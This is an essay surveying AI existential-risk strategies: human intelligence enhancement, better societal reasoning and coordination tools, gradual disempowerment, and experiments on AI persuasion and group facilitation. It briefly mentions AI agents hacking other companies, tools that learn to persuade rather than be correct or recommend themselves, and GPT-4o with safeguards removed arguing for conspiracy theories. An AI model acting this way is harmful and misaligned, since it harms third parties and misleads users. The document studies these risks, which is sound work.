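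If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that far above average. With roughly eight billion people alive, there is only about a 1% chance that even one exists. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so this level corresponds to an IQ of about 205, far beyond what any test can reliably measure. Benson-Tilsen chose it because it is well beyond anyone now alive, and he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk. He didn't derive it from the difficulty of alignment.

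In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen argues that ability matters so much because people can improve most technologies by trial and error, but not superhuman AI. He expects the first failure with such an AI to kill everyone, so people would have to find the right ideas by thinking. He also uses what philosophers call the reversal test. Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one.

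The reversal test is weaker than it looks. Today's institutions and habits have adapted to today's people, so a large change in either direction could do harm. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection himself.

### Ways to raise human ability

Benson-Tilsen's overview covers methods ranging from brain surgery to better research groups. He dismisses sleep, brain training and drugs that aid concentration because they won't produce geniuses. The main biological and technical candidates follow.

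| Method | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Parents have a child from a cell with many gene variants linked to high IQ | Unsolved stem-cell biology; the child has to grow up and can't consent |
| Gene editing in adults | Doctors edit such variants into living brain cells | Delivery and DNA damage; an optimistic ceiling of two to three standard deviations |
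| Brain emulation | Scientists simulate a scanned brain and then improve it | Poor understanding of slow processes in neurons; partial success could speed up dangerous AI |
| Electronic links | Electrodes connect distant brain areas, or two people's brains | Implants have under 10,000 connections and may need over a million; electrodes kill neurons |
| Transplanted neurons | Surgeons add at least 100 million lab-grown cells | Risky surgery; the new cells may not connect usefully |
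| Signalling molecules | Drugs bring back childlike states of learning | Unknown side effects; the adult brain may have lost the needed connections |

He thinks germline engineering is the method that will work. Geneticists can already compare the DNA of huge numbers of people and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many variants. The best scores he cites explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, which makes the correlation between score and IQ about one third. If scientists raise a future child's score by $S$ standard deviations, the expected gain is roughly

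$$\text{gain in IQ} \approx 15 \times S \times \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Picking the highest scorer out of ten random people gives an $S$ of about 1.5. To reach an $S$ of 10, scientists would have to repeat the selection over many generations of cells in the laboratory or edit a great many genes. The expected gain would then be 50 points, or 3.3 standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could take a few months and roughly $100,000 per genome, once scientists can make cultured cells go through the division that normally produces eggs and sperm. The main bottleneck is putting the right chemical marks on the resulting cell's DNA. These marks control which genes are active, and an embryo won't develop healthily without them.

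A gain of 3.3 standard deviations is less than half of seven, so the plan also depends on having many such children. If they averaged 3.3 and varied as much as other people do, about one in 9,300 would reach seven, or about 110 in a million. If the score improved enough to explain 25% of the variation, the same selection would add five standard deviations, and about one child in 44 would reach seven.

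These calculations assume that small genetic effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. A critic of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026), which defends this plan against the objection that AI will come too soon, calls that assumption a grave error. Side effects would also take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen accepts that pushing any trait too far is dangerous, but expects strong enhancement to be possible before that point.

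### Is there time for the children to grow up?

A child born today won't be doing research for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen concedes that his preferred method is almost useless if advanced AI arrives within 15 years. A reader of his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) guessed that enhancement would take about 50 years, because one lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried larger modifications. A more hopeful reply was that the technology might be ready in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding.

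Methods for making adults smarter would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a crash programme to develop them if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a programme, he doubts that adult methods would be faster than germline engineering. Germline engineers can learn which genes matter from billions of living people, while someone who tries a new treatment on an adult may wait a year for a single result. He expects a long series of these experiments to take decades.

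His main reply to the timing objection is that a late solution still helps in the worlds that last long enough to use it. Suppose that every year brings a chance $h$ that somebody builds a fatal AI, and that enhanced people end the danger as soon as they are ready. If better funding brings that date forward from year 50 to year 40, the gain in the chance of survival is

$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}.$$

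Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly risks of 5% and 10%. The table adds one lower and one higher figure.

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 40 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Gain from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

So the reply works for moderately short timelines and fails for very short ones. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. If humanity had an even chance of surviving each decade, it would have a one in 16 chance of lasting 40 years and a one in 32 chance of lasting 50, so the gain would be about three percentage points. All these figures assume that the enhanced people always succeed. If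 they succeeded half the time, the gain would be half as large.

The schedule is also tight. If the technology took ten years and the first children began research at 20 to 25, they would start between years 30 and 35 and have five to ten years to solve a problem that may require long chains of thought that can't be hurried.

Benson-Tilsen also disputes confident forecasts of short timelines. He argues that today's AIs got most of their abilities by absorbing human work, so their rapid progress is weak evidence of how well they think for themselves. AI agents have already outperformed experts at some bounded research, mostly by recombining known ideas. That fits his description, but it also shows that recombination can take a system far, possibly far enough to make it dangerous.

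### Why enhancement depends on a halt

A reader of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* asked whether extra effort should go to halting AI or to enhancing people. On the figures above, a halt is worth far more, if people can achieve one. A halt that cut the yearly risk from 5% to 1% would raise the chance of lasting 40 years from 13% to 67%. Without a halt, having enhanced people ready ten years earlier would add about five points.

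An imperfect halt only postpones the danger. If a halt has a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a century is 37%. Benson-Tilsen compares winning a pause without working on a lasting solution to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. If a perfect halt lasted 25 years and enhanced people were ready in year 40, there would be 15 dangerous years. Extending the halt by a year or having enhanced people ready a year sooner would each cut this to 14. He supports a halt as a top priority, but argues that enhancement is so neglected that one more person working on it could make an unusually large difference.

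Enhancement without a halt might make things worse. Suppose alignment would take 60 years at the present pace and dangerous AI would take 20. If enhanced people tripled the speed of both, alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AI less than seven. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the ways enhancement could raise the risk, and he gives reasons why AI capabilities might gain more than alignment does. Capabilities researchers can test their ideas, divide up the work and combine their results more easily than alignment researchers can. Companies would also pay very clever people to join them, while regulators would have less use for such people because their work depends more on patient persuasion.

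He distinguishes two kinds of capabilities research. "Red" research scales up proven ideas, so it needs large data centres that inspectors can find. "Blue" research looks for new ideas, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation. He expects enhancement to speed up blue research most. This is a serious problem for the combined strategy, because blue research is also the hardest kind to control during a halt. Scher and colleagues would ban it, but the ban would become harder to enforce as more people became able to do the work.

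Benson-Tilsen replies that if society pushes its cleverest people into dangerous research, correcting this is another difficult problem that needs more brainpower. Perhaps so, but he can answer almost any objection to enhancement this way, which makes it hard to see what would count against the plan. He also thinks that people would have less reason to want superhuman AI if there were plenty of human genius, and that cleverer AI researchers would see the danger sooner. He admits that some of the risks he lists make him hesitate.

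### What enhanced people would do differently

Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter people would solve alignment. If alignment were still too hard for them, they might design better enhancement, find a way to keep a stricter ban in force, or improve how society makes decisions. When someone asked Yudkowsky how they would solve alignment, he declined to give a method and said they could do it however they liked, once they no longer expected something to work when it sometimes doesn't.

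Critics reply that this is OpenAI's old plan with people in place of machines, since both leave the problem to a more capable researcher. They add that developers can test, copy and shut down an AI in ways that would be unethical with a person. Enhanced people, however, would start with human bodies, upbringings and motives, so others could place some trust in them without first solving alignment. But human motives include greed and ambition, and a small group of exceptionally able people could acquire a great deal of power. Benson-Tilsen worries that they might also become overconfident as a group and persuade everyone else to let them build AI.

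Yudkowsky's answer suggests that the enhanced people would most need the judgement to know when their own ideas are wrong, which IQ tests don't measure well. One commenter on the list of risks, who put their own IQ at 145, observed that millions of people are smarter still and almost none of them work on AI risk. If strategic judgement has little to do with intelligence, making people smarter may create harder strategic problems without producing people who can handle them.

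Benson-Tilsen agrees that alignment depends heavily on wisdom, humility and persistence, which have less to do with IQ than technical skill does. He wants enhancement available to many people so that some will have those qualities by chance. That would take a very large programme. If one person in 1,000 had the right judgement, independently of intelligence, then among ten million children from the group averaging 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, only about one would have that judgement and also reach seven standard deviations. He expects to conclude that enhancement is still valuable, as are good parenting and better reasoning in the society where these children grow up.

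### Ethical objections

Some objections to the germline method have nothing to do with AI. A child can't agree to the procedure, and children made to be brilliant may not want to spend their lives on alignment. Benson-Tilsen says the benefit to humanity must never become a reason to pressure parents. He wants parents to make the choice, without the state or doctors deciding which traits are good, and he considers this the difference between his aim and eugenics.

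Critics of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) doubt that the difference would hold in practice. One argues that he won't control how society uses the technology, and that groups who regard others as genetically inferior have a long record of discrimination and atrocity. Another says that just raising the subject again drives away people whose groups suffered under eugenics. In response, Benson-Tilsen proposes making access cheap and open, developing the technology in a liberal democracy first, and setting rules against pressuring parents. He roughly estimates that 30% of the public supports using such methods to raise intelligence, and 45% supports using them to prevent disease.

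## The case for improving how society reasons and coordinates

Benson-Tilsen hopes that enhanced children would grow up in a society that reasons better than today's. The other indirect routes also need such a society, because governments have to agree on a halt and keep to it, and companies have to judge when to trust an automated researcher. Some researchers therefore want to improve these decisions directly, through better institutions and better epistemics (how well people and institutions find out what is true and act on it).

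### Douglas's argument

Raymond Douglas (2025) presents the most ambitious version of this idea in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. His first premise is that basically nobody wants the world to end. If people destroy it anyway, it will be because they were too bad at working out what was true, steering their institutions or solving collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each has a reason not to. His other premises are that a society good enough at these things could mostly eliminate the risk of destroying itself, perhaps permanently, and that AI can help society get there. He expects the progress that makes AI more dangerous to also make much better coordination and judgement possible, partly by automating research in fields such as game theory and political science.

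Douglas concludes that massively improving collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy, possibly a higher priority than technical alignment. A competent enough society could sidestep the alignment problem for as long as necessary by not building anything it didn't know how to control.

This strategy helps however hard alignment turns out to be. The invented civilisation used to illustrate Carlsmith's formula had a 63.5% chance of survival. If better institutions let it stop in time in half of the cases where it would otherwise fail, its chance would rise to about 82%, roughly three times the gain from the better of the two plans in that example. The improvement would therefore be very valuable if anyone could achieve it.

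The first premise is nearly true by definition if "working out what was true" covers everything people might fail to understand. One of Douglas's readers objected that people could also die because they hadn't understood some important fact in time, such as that the first AI able to prove a certain theorem would go on to consume the Sun. Douglas agreed that he was leaving a lot out, and said he was confused about how to define the field. If the missing knowledge is about how AI minds work, then improving society's epistemics includes alignment research and the two are not alternatives, though a society that knows it lacks this knowledge can also choose to wait.

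Another reader pointed out that the plan needs AI to progress slowly enough for the helpful tools to come first. Douglas accepted that very fast progress would defeat it, but he thought people were getting far less from the models of 2025 than they could. Those models might already be good enough for tools that everyone needs, such as a personal adviser. Tools for international negotiation might need stronger AI, but only a few people would have to use them.

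### Three kinds of tools

Douglas says little about what people should build. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research non-profit Forethought, is more specific. In it, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose proposal for truthful AI Soares had criticised, divide the useful applications into three clusters. Epistemic tools help people see problems coming and plan for them. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. Risk-targeted tools, such as automated alignment research, each deal with a particular danger. Forethought has since published designs for many such tools.

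Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes an epistemic tool called reliability tracking. The software would collect a person's or organisation's public statements and pick out factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the speaker did. Readers would see a score for each type of statement and could look up the reasons for it.

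Suppose a minister has to decide whether a company may release a powerful model in return for a promise to keep testing it. If a tool for checking the company's record showed that it had kept only three of its last ten safety promises, the minister would have good reason to insist on outside testing first. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes another tool, which would forecast events as well as the best human forecasters do. The minister could use it to estimate how likely a serious accident was.

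Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, so money is a minor obstacle. Getting people to use and trust the ratings is harder. Unreliable speakers will have a reason to discredit the tool, and perhaps to create rival ones. They may also sue, or delete old statements that turned out badly.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes automated negotiation. Each party would have an AI delegate that learns what it wants. A neutral system would receive private information from all sides without passing it on, and search for a deal that everyone likes. In a related design, an AI inspector would check one side's secret records and tell the other only whether the deal was being kept.

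An inspector could change a decision even if nobody's goals changed. Imagine two companies that each value a joint slowdown at 10, racing ahead alone at 8, and racing against each other at 4. A company that slows down while its rival races gets nothing. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability $q$, it does better by slowing down when

$$10q > 8q + 4(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

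If each company is only 50% sure that the other will slow down, both will race, although both would prefer to slow down together. An inspection system that raised their confidence to 90% would lead both to slow down, even if no one learned anything new about alignment.

Such a system doesn't exist yet. Forethought says that nobody can currently provide the security that high-stakes negotiations need, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI delegates serve their users' real interests rather than please them. Mathematical results also show that the parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. Forethought suggests practising on small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

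Better information security is one risk-targeted tool. A company whose models are easy to steal has less reason to slow down, because a thief could keep developing its best model. AI that found and fixed security weaknesses in the company's computers would reduce that worry.

Companies will eventually build many of these tools to make money. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that having them even a few months sooner could matter, because a protective ability might then come into use before the dangerous one it protects against. People can bring a tool into use sooner by collecting training data, writing tests for the task, persuading AI companies to set aside computing power, or making the tool easier to adopt. This work can start without the broad agreement that a halt to AI development would require.

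In March 2025 they thought that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) should already be focusing on such tools, and that more than half might eventually do so. Their reasons are that few people work on this, many can work on it in parallel, and it could direct huge amounts of AI labour. These are good reasons for more people to join, but they don't justify any particular percentage.

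### When AI builds the tools

The main obstacles to tools that help society reason and coordinate will change as AI systems take over more programming and research. A few years ago, language models weren't good enough for most of these tools. Now they are good enough for many, but too few people are developing the tools. Once AI can do the development, anyone with enough computing power could build a strong tool quickly. The hardest parts would then be telling whether a tool was right and getting people to trust the tools that deserved it.

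Forecasting is the easiest case, because people eventually learn which forecasts were right. Developers can also test a model on past questions if its training data stops before the answers were known. They have no such test for a tool that helps people think about philosophy or long-term strategy. If they train it on what users find helpful, it may learn to be persuasive rather than correct, and the users might never notice. Carlsmith saw the same difficulty in automating conceptual research, so improving how society reasons doesn't avoid it entirely. A tool that only finds evidence for people to check is much safer to rely on than one whose conclusions they have to accept.

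People could also keep trusting popular tools that don't deserve it, for instance because the tools recommend themselves over better rivals. Outsiders could detect this more easily if they could audit how the tools work. Improving an AI's reasoning may also speed up progress in AI capabilities, because good research depends largely on good reasoning.

Coordination tools could do more direct harm. Forethought warns that they could help criminals, companies that want to fix prices, or a small group planning a coup. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with believable threats. Forethought expects some coordination tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could also use them to organise against such groups. It isn't yet confident which designs are best.

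### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Better institutions may be necessary even if researchers solve alignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument for this. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People have some explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, so neither can ignore them for long. AI that can fill these roles would weaken both kinds of control.

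They compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens. A hypothetical government that gets 80% of its revenue from wage taxes can't survive a long general strike. If AI companies paid 80% of its revenue and workers only 5%, it could wait for the strikers to give up.

People usually correct one system with another. If companies mistreat workers, for example, voters can ask the government to step in. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this will stop working if AI weakens human influence over all these systems at once. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and culture, and a government that needs fewer workers has less reason to resist that influence.

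This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because competition could still favour the owners who depend least on other people. Carlsmith doesn't count power that people give to AIs willingly as loss of control, so a society could meet his standard for Safety and still lose its influence this way. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours likewise says in *Gradual disempowerment* that people could be disempowered or even die out without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping the whole system of people, institutions and AIs responsive to human interests.

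The process might begin before AIs can work alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, workers will probably compete first against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the assistants distort what their users value, important work will increasingly reflect values that people don't hold.

The best reason to put alignment first is that people could then ask an aligned superintelligence to repair their institutions. Douglas considers an AI that takes over the work of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Someone would still have to decide whom the AI should serve. If it serves an institution, people still have to steer that institution. If it serves some combination of everyone's preferences, people have to work out how to combine them, which is a different hard problem. An aligned AI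 could help with either problem, but only if the people in charge of it wanted that help.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that corrects it, even though people who feel threatened by a technology form movements and demand new laws. He doesn't think this resistance will go smoothly. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before such AI exists, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making customers withdraw their money.

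Jedlička's objection makes it seem less likely that people would gradually lose power without resisting. But strikes and boycotts work because someone needs the workers or customers, and AI would reduce that need. So resistance is most likely to succeed early, and it will do more good if institutions can turn it into workable rules.

### The pace of institutions

Another argument for working on institutions doesn't depend on a threat of disempowerment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of AI progress will. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask how regulators could make testing quicker and more efficient, rather than accept the delay as fixed.

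Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI's effects in the same class as those of electricity and the internet. By November 2026 they and Bommasani expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. Society therefore can't rely on every developer to align its models, or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They favour many defences, including alignment, and consider the most neglected to be resilience, which is society's ability to suffer accidents and attacks without collapsing.

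Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation and therefore focus on slowing AI down.

The argument's weakness is that slow institutions mainly hold back people who need permission. A drug company has to wait for a regulator, but a criminal doesn't, and neither did the OpenAI agents that were hacking other companies by July 2026. Slow adoption might therefore delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. If Soares is right about superintelligence, no amount of resilience would protect society from a hostile one. Resilience is most useful against AIs that can do serious damage but that people can still defeat.

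Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, use "reverse alignment" to mean the neglected work of redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that society is ready for AI. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a society that isn't ready. AI makes surveillance cheaper, for instance, so governments could become much more powerful before courts and rights of appeal adapt. It also produces text and computer code faster than people can check them. In a survey of experts for Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and the vast majority wanted institutions to lead a coordinated effort to build resilience.

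Weyl and colleagues offer several historical examples of successful reform. In the Progressive Era, Americans created antitrust laws and independent regulators to deal with industrial monopolies. At Bretton Woods, 44 countries set up institutions to stabilise the world economy. Taiwan adopted online tools that find agreement between divided groups. So societies can rebuild their institutions to suit new conditions. But the countries at Bretton Woods had been through the Great Depression and were still fighting the Second World War, and Taiwan's reforms began after protesters had occupied the legislature for three weeks. If the first failure with superintelligence could be fatal, as Benson-Tilsen expects, people would have to reform their institutions without such a shock to motivate them.

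### Is an institution easier to steer than an AI?

Douglas lists the objection that his own plan might require people to solve a "civilizational alignment problem" that could be difficult in similar ways to AI alignment. Institutions can resist correction, as misaligned AIs might. Overseers often can't judge an institution's work, and a department can develop aims of its own, such as protecting its budget.

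A reader replied that existing institutions are far better aligned than an AI with the same powers would probably be. The Federal Reserve pursues "maximum employment and stable prices" within the law. It makes mistakes, but it doesn't try to take over the country. If someone built an AI with the Federal Reserve's powers that behaved as well as the Federal Reserve does, people would say alignment had been solved.

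The same reader still thought institutions might be the harder problem, and gave some of the reasons in this table. The last two rows give reasons against this view.

| | AI system | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Looking inside | Researchers can measure every part of a network, though they understand little of it | Much of what matters happens in people's heads |
| Testing | Developers can run many copies through staged situations | Nobody can copy a central bank |
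| Correcting | Training changes behaviour through many small adjustments | Reformers change laws, budgets and staff, with less predictable results |
| Starting point | The most powerful systems don't exist yet | Powerful institutions already exist and may resist reform |
| Motives | Training may produce aims that nobody chose | Staff have familiar human motives and can refuse an order |
| Speed | A system may act faster than people can respond | Large organisations usually act slowly enough for others to object |

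Douglas said he hadn't meant to claim that either problem was harder, and that a fair standard for comparing them was hard to find. People have much more experience with institutions and have survived many institutional failures. Some of that advantage will disappear as institutions replace their staff with AI. A ministry run mostly by AI agents would act much faster and have few employees who could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

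Making an institution more capable does not necessarily make it serve people well. India's digital identity system gave hundreds of millions of people access to financial services, but Weyl and colleagues report that authentication failures also denied food rations and pensions to some of the most vulnerable. Douglas sees a similar tension in his own plan. Governments may need more power to prevent catastrophes, so democratic oversight would have to become much stronger at the same time to guard against a lasting dictatorship.

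### Disagreements that clear thinking doesn't settle

Douglas says that some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI in return for medical advances that come soon enough to save them or their families. Suppose that rushing ahead with AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise produces a cure for every disease within a few years. Rushing would raise a dying person's chance of survival from almost nothing to 80%, but lower a healthy child's from nearly 100% to 80%. The two could therefore want opposite things even if both understood the situation perfectly.

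This is an exception to Douglas's first premise, because people who don't want the world to end may still accept a chance of it. Better verification wouldn't be enough to restrain them. If one of the two companies valued racing alone at 12 instead of 8, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. Restraining it would take politics as much as better reasoning, because the others would have to make racing less attractive, perhaps with penalties that reduced its value to below 10, or offer something in exchange, such as faster work on narrow medical AI.

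Another of Douglas's readers imagined a future with a few well-coordinated factions, each mostly clear-thinking and peaceful among its own members, but almost all wrong about something crucial and in fierce conflict with each other. Tools that help people cooperate only within their own group could make such conflicts worse, because organised groups fight more effectively. Tools that work across groups are better. For example, Community Notes, on the social network X, adds a correction to a post only when readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. An automated negotiator would similarly look for deals that suit every side. But the most powerful factions have the most to lose by letting a neutral system settle their disputes, and Forethought's designs don't yet include a way to persuade them.

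Douglas's second premise is also too strong if it means that society could reach a certain level of competence and then stop improving. One reader called better reasoning and coordination an infinite endeavour, and Douglas agreed. He now describes the aim as a tipping point, after which society can keep solving new problems. The risk of catastrophe would have to keep falling after that point. If it stayed at 1% a year, society would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. If it began at 1% and fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 82%.

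A last worry is that the necessary level of coordination might be unbearable, with individuals reduced to something like worker bees. Douglas thinks this is possible but unlikely, because society probably needs to rule out only a few activities, and better technology should let it do so with less loss of freedom. He hasn't worked out in detail what such a society would look like, and he wants people to put serious effort into working that out and learning whether it is feasible.

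## Do AI tools improve public reasoning and cooperation?

The case for better institutions depends on the assumption that AI can help people find out what is true and act on it together. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on tens of thousands of people, mostly paid participants who spent a few minutes talking to a chatbot or to each other. The results show what AI can do for people who have agreed to use it, but it is much less clear whether ministries, companies and distrustful citizens would use the same tools, or whether using them would change their decisions.

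### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI tools help comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Corrections usually have modest effects on such beliefs, and often none on committed believers. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with a language model weakened these beliefs much more, and that the effect had hardly changed two months later.

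In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model summarized the answer in a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking to an AI that argued against it. In one experiment with 903 people, average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

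In another experiment, with 1,290 people, the team changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell about as much when participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. But when the team told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to feeling. The groups were small, so the team would probably have missed any difference smaller than about half the full effect.

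A single written message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. A message is much easier to deliver, though this one responded to reasons the reader had just given.

The participants were Americans who take part in online studies for money, and they were better educated and less religious than the general population. They didn't know in advance that the study was about conspiracy theories, which makes it less likely that only open-minded believers signed up. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, as did people whose friends and family shared the belief. Many believers therefore do respond to the right evidence. This supports one step in the argument for AI tools, but giving up a false belief, such as that the moon landing was faked, doesn't by itself lead to better decisions.

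### Groups that have to decide

Committees, cabinets and boards make most of the decisions that the institutional route depends on, but their members often discuss what everybody knows and never mention what only one of them knows. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 2026) tested whether AI could help. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. All the members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two facts that the others didn't. The researchers arranged the information so that each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate, and a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew.

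In two thirds of the groups, an AI followed the discussion. When it judged that help would be useful, it summarised the conversation, encouraged a quiet member to speak or argued for an option that the group was neglecting. It didn't have the right answer. Groups without an AI chose correctly in 15 of 46 cases (33%). Groups with an AI that addressed everyone and groups in which each member had a private AI assistant each chose correctly in 26 of 46 cases (57%).

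With so few groups, the true benefit could be anything from slight to very large. Part of the gain may also have come from AI helping people agree, rather than helping them use what they knew. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and AI help made unanimous votes much more common. Groups with private assistants did just as well as those with a shared AI, even though they did not reveal significantly more hidden facts than unaided groups.

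*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, was less encouraging. In it, 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though most groups came close to agreeing without help and had little room to improve. Participants still preferred to have a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation did not become more equal.

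The facilitators also changed how groups divided their money. Groups with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget than unaided groups did. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI's summaries repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more established. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so someone should replicate it before anyone relies on the exact figure. If the result holds up, a facilitator with no aims of its own can influence a group's decision without the group noticing.

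The results from the hiring and charity tasks don't apply directly to negotiations over AI, which would involve both hidden facts and serious conflict. The hiring task had a right answer that depended on hidden facts, while the charity task involved little conflict and had no right answer.

### Finding words that opponents can accept

Google DeepMind has also built a system for groups that disagree, called the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a group first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these rankings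 to hold a simulated election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

The election favours common ground over a minority's strong preferences. Suppose two people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Only one person ranks B first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins.

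The original experiments, published as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after the discussion. The preference was modest, at a little over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The system gave minority opinions proportionate weight at first and somewhat more after the round of criticism.

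*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason together freely. A more practical worry is that a statement can win everyone's approval because it is vague or because everyone in the group shares the same mistake. The experiments measured approval and agreement, which matter a great deal in a negotiation but don't show that the group was right.

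Tessler and colleagues cite the reform of American kidney allocation as an example of what public deliberation can achieve. Patients, doctors and advocates produced a fairer system, but it took them 20 years. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators need several minutes, so faster drafting alone would save very little of those 20 years. Saving more would require consulting many more people at once. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but every participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

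Public bodies have begun to use simpler tools. *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026) describes a study of 50 cases in 22 countries, which found that the most common uses were sorting large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. This shows that governments will adopt AI for consultation, but it does not show whether they then make better decisions.

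### Notes that readers approve

Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, is already working in public. A reader of *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* called it probably the most successful recent tool of its kind, and pointed out that it relies on fairly simple algorithms. By late 2025, bots were writing some of the notes. People still have to approve them in the usual way, but a bot can have a note ready before a misleading post has spread. Forethought estimates that writing one costs one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

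Requiring approval from across the political spectrum protects readers against one-sided notes, but it also makes notes hardest to publish on the most divisive subjects. Approval shows that readers found a note helpful, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in what they believe or share. The success of single messages in the conspiracy experiments gives some reason to expect such a change, but a public note can't address each reader's own reasons for a belief.

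### The same abilities used to mislead

AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Three of the four experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved on the scale from 0 to 100.

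| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Share of false claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Up 13.6 points | Down 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary safeguards | Up 11.9 points | Down 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Ordinary safeguards, told to use only accurate arguments | Up 4.6 points | Down 11.0 points | 5.9% |

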